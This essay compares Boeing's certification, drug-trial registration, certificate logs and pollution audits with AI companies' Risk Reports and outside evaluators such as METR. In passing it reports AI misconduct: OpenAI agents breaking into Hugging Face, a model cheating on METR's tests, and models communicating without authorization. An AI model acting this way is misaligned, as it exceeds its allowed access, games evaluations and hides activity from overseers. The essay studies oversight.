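Several supports for delegation had weakened by the time of the MAX. When the FAA appointed engineers individually, they owed their position to the agency and could talk to it directly. A former Boeing engineer who worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone under ODA.

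The FAA was supposed to review the novel and critical items itself, but it could do so only if it recognized them. It depended on Boeing to identify them, and Boeing had a commercial reason to describe MCAS as a small change. A bigger or more experienced oversight office might have asked more questions. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers warned that audits after the fact would catch few unsafe designs. They said expecting a company with large sums at stake to always make the right finding "contradicts human nature".

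The rules were also out of date. The FAA's review team found no studies supporting the guidance on how fast pilots react. That guidance probably caused fewer problems when the faults it covered were simple and familiar, but a faulty sensor on the MAX set off several confusing alarms at once.

### Repairs and the return of authority

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of these failures. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The agency also approves the people whom manufacturers choose to act on its behalf, gives them FAA advisers, and can fine supervisors who interfere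 with their work.

These changes restored some of the independence that representatives had lost, but Boeing still employed them. In 2021 the inspector general doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing and made 14 recommendations. The FAA accepted them all. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the agency was also still short of engineering resources. In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had required under the act found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had reorganized its ODA unit, which made interference with representatives less likely, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them through their pay and furlough ranking.

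A month earlier, a panel covering an unused door opening had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to make a repair and left no record.

The missing bolts were a failure to build the aircraft as designed, whereas MCAS was a fault in the design. Each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects. The FAA was therefore doing the final check itself, but no one noticed that the bolts were missing.

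According to View from the Wing, FAA officials had tried to return this authority in August 2023, but the door-plug accident halted the attempt. The inspector general found that the officials had no objective criteria for returning it, that problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the officials had based their case for the 787 on three inspections.

The FAA then returned the authority in stages. In May 2025, it renewed Boeing's overall ODA for three years, and from September, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) announced that its findings on production quality were comparable to Boeing's. Boeing resumed issuing certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on July 20, 2026, while the FAA continued its inspections and audits.

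Alternating the weeks gave the FAA much better evidence than three inspections had. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results and wanted its authority back, so its employees may have been more careful than they will be in a busier year. The comparison also covered only whether finished aircraft matched their approved designs. The same check on a new MAX in 2018 would have missed the problem with MCAS, because the system matched the design the FAA had approved.

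## Can publishing rules and results hold a company to them?

If Boeing had published its test pilot's slow response to MCAS beside the FAA's assumption about how fast pilots react, an airline or a pilots' union might have asked why the two differed. Publication is an easy remedy when a company judges its own product, and most leading AI companies already use some form of it.

Publishing can hold a company to its rule if the company states the rule before the test and publishes the result, and someone who can penalize the company for a failure compares the two. The heater maker could announce in January that no casing may exceed 70°C after eight hours on a carpet. In March it could post the readings from all ten heaters it tested, and the shops could use them to decide whether to stock the product.

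Any of these steps can fail. If the rule says only that the casing must stay reasonably cool, no temperature reading can show that the company broke it. If the company tests forty heaters and posts only the ten coolest results, readers see ten passes. If it withholds the test conditions as a trade secret, readers can't interpret the temperatures. Even complete, honest figures will change nothing if the only person who studies them is a hobbyist whose purchases barely affect the company.

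### Declaring what a drug trial will measure

Medical researchers have a strong version of this remedy. A trial of a heart drug can measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and much else. If a useless drug has a one-in-twenty chance of appearing to work on any single measure, it has a 64% chance of appearing to work on at least one of twenty independent measures. The researchers can then write their paper only about the measure on which it appeared to work.

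To prevent this, researchers name a primary outcome in advance, which is the measure that will determine whether the trial succeeds. In 2000, the United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry for these declarations, under a 1997 law that Scientific American describes.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares trials from before and after the registry opened. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onward. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

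Kaplan and Irvin tested several other explanations. The later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Drug companies had helped to fund or supply 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have pushed the results toward benefit. The strongest evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the one they had declared. If the researchers had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results, the later record might have looked much like the earlier one.

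Still, other things changed between the two periods. In Kaplan and Irvin's table, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. Registration could have stopped those researchers from switching outcomes when they published, but it can't have shaped how they designed the trials. Patients in the later trials were probably also getting better ordinary care, which left less room for a new drug to help.

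The outcomes that the trials measured changed too. About half of the earlier trials used something like blood pressure, weight or artery width, which is easier to improve than survival. Only four of the later ones did. A rough sorting of the outcomes in the tables suggests that this change doesn't explain the whole drop. Among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, successes fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Registration probably accounts for part of the decline, but these 55 trials aren't enough to tell how much.

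Registration also does little if nobody compares the declaration with the paper. A project called COMPare made that comparison for 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between October 2015 and January 2016. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the project found that the papers left out 354 outcomes the researchers had declared in advance and added 357 undeclared ones without saying so. A later literature review, *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, cites a survey of 27 studies in which the median rate of mismatch between registered and published primary outcomes was 31%.

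The journals could have refused these papers or demanded corrections. But *COMPare*, the project's own account of 58 misreported trials, describes editors who defended the papers. One response said pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Two journals said they lacked space to report every declared outcome, although the papers each included several new ones.

The editors reasonably pointed out that researchers sometimes choose a poor measure and realize this during the trial. The reporting standard for trials already allows researchers to change an outcome if they say so in the paper, and COMPare objected to undeclared changes. A company could likewise replace a bad safety test without breaking its commitment, as long as it published the old test, the new one and the date of the change.

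### How browser makers caught Symantec

A public record helped put one of the largest issuers of website security certificates out of that business. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a particular encryption key belongs to that web address. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and almost any of them can vouch for any site, so one careless authority can put users of any site at risk.

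For years, few people besides the victims could see a wrongly issued certificate. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and obtained a certificate for Google's address, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran. Engineers at Google responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates.

An authority submits each certificate to a log, which returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. A browser that enforces the system rejects certificates without such receipts. The log computes a short code from all its entries. Altering or deleting an old entry would change the code, and anyone who had kept an earlier code could prove the tampering. Owners of web addresses can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

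The authority therefore can't publish only the certificates it issued properly, because browsers will not accept unpublished ones. The rule is also easy to apply, since it depends only on whether the owner of the address asked for the certificate.

In September 2015 Google found a log entry for a certificate in its own name that it had not requested. Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued it. Symantec said that employees had created it during testing. It dismissed those employees and reported 23 such test certificates. Google found more within minutes by searching the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 web addresses, and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016.

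In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more improper certificates in the logs. When the browser makers questioned Symantec, they learned that it had let outside partners check applicants' identities with too little supervision. Google said at least 30,000 certificates were affected. Symantec replied that only 127 had been wrongly issued, and called Google's account exaggerated and misleading.

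Google decided to withdraw Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates in stages, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, adopted a similar plan. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, in 2017. By October 2018 Chrome rejected all certificates that depended on Symantec's old systems.

The logs gave outsiders enough evidence to ask precise questions, though they did not reveal the whole problem. Symantec had to answer because the browser makers could make its certificates worthless. The process still took three years from the first discovery, partly because Symantec had issued so many certificates that a sudden ban would have broken a large part of the web. Google also had conflicting interests, since it had been a victim of Symantec's errors and launched its own certificate authority in January 2017. Mozilla's agreement made it harder to dismiss the decision as a move against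 a competitor.

An AI company has no equivalent of the browser makers. Its customers can leave, but no small group of outsiders both checks each model and has the power to cut the company off from most of its users.

### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of flaws, to protect model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could do. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

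In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator it met, according to documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

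OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, the last to join, scored lowest, with 13.3%. The average was 53.3% in the paper's results, but the abstracts of its published versions give 53% and 54%.

The companies did worst on securing model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was 17%. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but that can't be right. No company scored above two-thirds on this commitment, so the average would have been under 21% even if the other five had all scored that much.

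A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. Except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and describing security arrangements in detail could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points but reply that at least one company met each of the security indicators from public documents alone, so the others could probably say more at little risk.

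High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got a full score for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them got it because they don't make models that produce either. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The wording of the commitments caused much of the trouble. Companies had promised to work on "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" without defining what would count as failing. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough, and that companies report on their actions after six months. They would also like those reports to clarify whether a company changed its behavior or merely described what it was already doing,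 since publication alone doesn't show this.

### What Anthropic's Risk Reports must contain

Since its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's RSP has required more demanding publication. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models that were publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models used only inside the company if they could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either by automating research or by acting against their developers' intentions (misalignment).

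In each report, Anthropic must set out which catastrophic risks it considered, the evidence on what each model can do, and the protections in place. It must estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, Anthropic must say so, even when competitors' models are just as dangerous. It must also describe noteworthy departures from the protections set out in the previous report.

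The last requirement gives readers something to compare. But the policy requires Anthropic either to keep its practices in line with the earlier description or to track and report the changes. The company can therefore weaken a protection and still comply if it reports the change later, though it must make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

Unlike a registered drug trial, the policy also does not fix its tests in advance. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It dropped prespecified tests in 2024 because they might miss new dangers or raise alarms too early. The medical editors made the same argument, and it is stronger for AI because models change faster than heart drugs. But this means Anthropic chooses much of its evidence after seeing how a model behaves,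 and outsiders have no declared list to check that evidence against.

A company can change even its written thresholds between reports. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. In May 2026 the company narrowed it to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report found that Anthropic's models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

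Anthropic published the change, so critics could object to it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi thinks replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He expects any leading company to adjust a threshold that its model has crossed without causing harm. He argues that companies should sometimes follow a rule they now think is mistaken, despite the drawbacks.

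Anthropic comes closer to declaring its test in advance in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people for reporting such flaws. The deadline was January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and records that the company completed the goal on October 6, 2026. However, Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the outcome itself, and the RSP describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments".

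### Who sees the full report, and who approves it

Anthropic can redact the public version to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or personal privacy, or avoid helping someone cause harm, and the policy allows other reasons. Some details plainly need to be redacted, such as how a weapons filter fails. Since July 2026 the company has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason for each.

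At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received it. They now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says this is because some information that matters to the risk assessment is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

Unlike outsiders, these 200 people can compare the public text with the original. They can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. This makes a serious deception harder to keep secret. But they work for the company, as Boeing's authorized representatives did, and although the policy sets a minimum number of them, it doesn't specify how Anthropic should choose them.

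The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Outside review is required in some circumstances and otherwise occasional. When METR's staff reviewed one section of the August report, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

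### What the August 2026 report disclosed

The most serious disclosure in the August report concerned filters that block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, The Next Web reports, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations.

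Anthropic used another of its models to search every message people sent in that period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but nearly all came from the company's own teams or deliberate tests of the models. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The February report did not cover any of this, though it was happening at the time. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and it now rates the risk its models posed then as low, up from the "very low" it published. A careful outside reader could not have caught the error, because the company did not know about it either. Anthropic added that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems remained unknown.

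Zvi had been skeptical of Risk Reports, but he said the August report proved him wrong because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. Those disclosures are good evidence of candor. It is harder to tell whether publication also made the company safer, because the gap had closed four months before the report came out. The duty to revisit earlier reports may have led Anthropic to search more thoroughly, or it may have investigated for its own reasons.

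Readers still had to take one important omission on trust. Anthropic gave an instance of its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the section on misalignment misrepresented or concealed anything. The model's review, which took 24 minutes, found the section largely faithful. But it criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that it rated among the most informative about how the company's models behave, and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic printed the criticism and called it fair, but still left the incident out. Without the review, outsiders would not have known that the missing passage mattered, although a company's own product is hardly an independent reviewer.

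### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

Besides their safety frameworks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish documents about particular models, called system cards at OpenAI and model cards at Google DeepMind. With Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google DeepMind added a separate report assessing the model against the company's framework. These documents can contain more detail about one model than a Risk Report does. But a company that reports mainly when it releases a model has less reason to describe models it uses only internally, or protections that lapsed between releases. Anthropic's August report, by contrast, covered an internal model, known only as Model 2, that the company has no plans to release.

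OpenAI also publishes outside this routine, as it did with its finding about Astra and its reports on incidents involving its own models. Neither competitor has Anthropic's fixed cycle of reports that assess the company's overall risk and correct the previous assessment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, a research organization in Oxford, expresses hope that other companies will adopt Risk Reports but notes that these reports still rely largely on self-reporting. In August 2026 The Next Web wrote that no competitor had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards.

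Differences in disclosure can penalize the more open company. Anthropic's disclosure led to a headline about 133 million unfiltered chats, while a competitor that had the same gap but didn't report it would have attracted no attention. A company that expects this treatment has a reason to search less thoroughly for problems or describe them more vaguely. The penalty would fall more evenly if every developer had to report the same things at the same intervals.

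A company's disclosures can also be more useful when other companies make their own. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic on August 10 about incidents involving its models and found the reply incomplete. OpenAI had meanwhile disclosed that one of its teams noticed unauthorized communication by its models in late May but that nobody escalated the matter. Casar cited this disclosure when he repeated a question that Anthropic had not answered. He also noted that Anthropic had not said whether it would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it had guardrails to prevent a recurrence. One member of Congress can't compel a company to answer such a letter, though the letter can embarrass it.

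## Can outside evaluators and advisers restrain the company that chooses them?

A member of Congress who writes to an AI company sees only what the company sends back. Some companies let outsiders see more, by asking advisers for an opinion before a decision or by letting evaluators examine the evidence. The heater maker might ask a retired fire chief whether a casing that reaches 80°C is acceptable, and hire a laboratory to measure the casing. The fire chief knows only what the company has told him, so he may give excellent advice without ever learning that the casing reaches 95°C on a carpet. The laboratory could find that out if the company sends it an ordinary heater and lets it choose which floor to test it on.

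The company usually has some influence over its outside evaluators and advisers. How much depends on who selects them, who pays them, who decides what they see, who can edit what they publish, and who can end the arrangement.

### Advisers who could only resign

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018 to advise it on AI in policing. In its first report, in June 2019, the board recommended against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon announced that it would not sell the feature. The company had its own doubts about whether the technology worked well enough, so it may have given up little by following the advice.

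Three years later, when Axon consulted the board about a small trial in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers, members voted eight to four against it. On June 2, 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools. The board had not reviewed this much broader plan, and members had urged the company to hold back. Within days Axon paused the project, and nine board members resigned.

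The resignations embarrassed Axon because the board had worked for four years and people took its members seriously. But members can resign only once, and the company chooses whom to consult next. Axon also did not follow the advice on face recognition indefinitely. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list. Axon called the trial early research and said it was not launching a product.

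In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had given any advice or had a chance to restrain the company.

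### What changed when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Evaluators see more than advisers do, but they may have reasons to misreport what they find. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy for misreporting in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' emissions and reported to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

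Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Researchers who sent their own teams to measure found that 59% broke it. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit.

In the two-year experiment, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group went on hiring auditors as before. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so factories couldn't pick lenient auditors or drop strict ones. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the factories, which is called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

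Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so lack of skill can't explain the false readings. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

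The factories had a reason to clean up because the regulator received the reports and could shut factories down. If honest reports had gone only to the factories' managers, little might have changed. The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, since the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. An AI company that gave up only its power to pay the evaluator should not expect the same improvement.

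### Who picks and pays an AI company's reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside evaluators rather than having them assigned at random. This has led experts to question the evaluators' independence, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Anthropic's RSP limits whom the company can choose to review a Risk Report. Reviewers must have experience with testing for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. The reviewing organization, the people who do the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of those people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at the company. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust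 must approve the choice.

These are sensible rules, but they apply only when a review takes place. The policy requires one if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is redacted too heavily for a reader to meaningfully assess its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so the company's own judgment largely determines whether an outside review is required. The trust can also request a review, though that review may be private. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but this check does not assess whether its decisions were good.

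Some evaluators have avoided depending on companies' money. METR took no payment from Anthropic for an eleven-week assessment in 2026 and accepted only free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. When it announced this arrangement, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Such funding would resemble the central pool in Gujarat, but someone other than Anthropic would have to run it.

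OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, and some decline. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it promised that payment would never depend on an assessor's results. This rules out paying for favorable results, but assessors could still be lenient in order to be hired again. Auditors in Gujarat shaded their readings without being bribed, because a strict auditor could lose next year's contract.

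An evaluator that takes no money still needs access. METR can test any public model, but it can study unreleased models and internal records only while the companies allow it.

### What METR's reviews changed at Anthropic

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed this part of the report and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its staff used the model, but METR thought the survey showed little because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

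METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published both its original review and a version updated for the expected changes to show readers what the criticism had achieved. The review led Anthropic to work on its argument, but the company had already released Opus 4.6.

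METR's review of the August report went further because Anthropic gave it a private version and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private and public versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested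 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

How close the estimate came to two is important because of the RSP. Under the policy, one way for Anthropic to reach the threshold for automated research is for AI progress to double in speed, if automation plausibly caused much of the doubling and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. The company would then have to get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but someone who read only that sentence could not have known how close the company was to the threshold. METR could point this out because it had seen both versions.

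On the same day in November, METR published a broader study, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

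Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This is a serious argument, since publishing them could increase the risk METR was studying. But it would also suit a company with something to hide. Readers have to rely on METR to tell them whether the redactions were justified, though that is still better than having only Anthropic's word.

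Evaluators can have more practical influence if a company involves them before a release. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained copies to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method and results. In response, OpenAI improved its testing procedure and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. OpenAI still decided what to do with the results.

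### Who can stop an evaluator from publishing

OpenAI's 2025 contracts required its assessors to get written approval before publishing their research. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and anything the assessors discovered by using them. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

In 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. The post still reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. But METR warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

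METR had obtained better terms earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. The companies could decide which non-public information METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy.

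Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could also withdraw for any reason, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. A company that disliked its private results could therefore have dropped out of the public report without readers knowing. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the report left out some interesting supporting details without a note.

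METR openly explained why it had agreed to this. Its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Each of these decisions might be reasonable on its own, but they all favored the companies, even though METR took no fee. The heater maker's doubtful calls all favored the heater in much the same way. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards on disclosure in future assessments.

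### Working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit to investigate. They began with two days on site and eventually got six. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, but the researchers themselves described this limitation.

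Embedded evaluators are meant to have more time and see more. On September 12 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent evaluators. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, but that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

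Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work inside the company. In November, OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Office space, company computers and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, records and staff, which OpenAI agrees with each assessor |
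| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | A defined topic for each assessor |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may publicly dispute a redaction | Confidential information; Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions |
| Delay | METR had proposed timely publication | OpenAI's protocols include disclosure periods before publication |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

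Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models from METR. It withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for competitors, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company tries to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

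Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't make them leave, and they work for an agency that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR can tell the public what it finds, but Anthropic invited it and decides how to respond.

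OpenAI's assessors have narrower assignments. METR will study misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. A team of six from Apollo has four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests, and says the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides on any request for more access.

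Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi compares this to contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He also notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could therefore evaluate the models very well and still not discover that OpenAI had broken its own rules.

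Several safety researchers told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the program fell far short of Altman's promise. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for two weeks, for example, Apollo could report this only if it found the logs or OpenAI confirmed it, though it could disclose that OpenAI had refused to.

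OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI and Transluce have already agreed that they intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. Some of the terms are also useful safeguards. Transluce will publish which access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse. Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can complain directly to that committee if management obstructs it.

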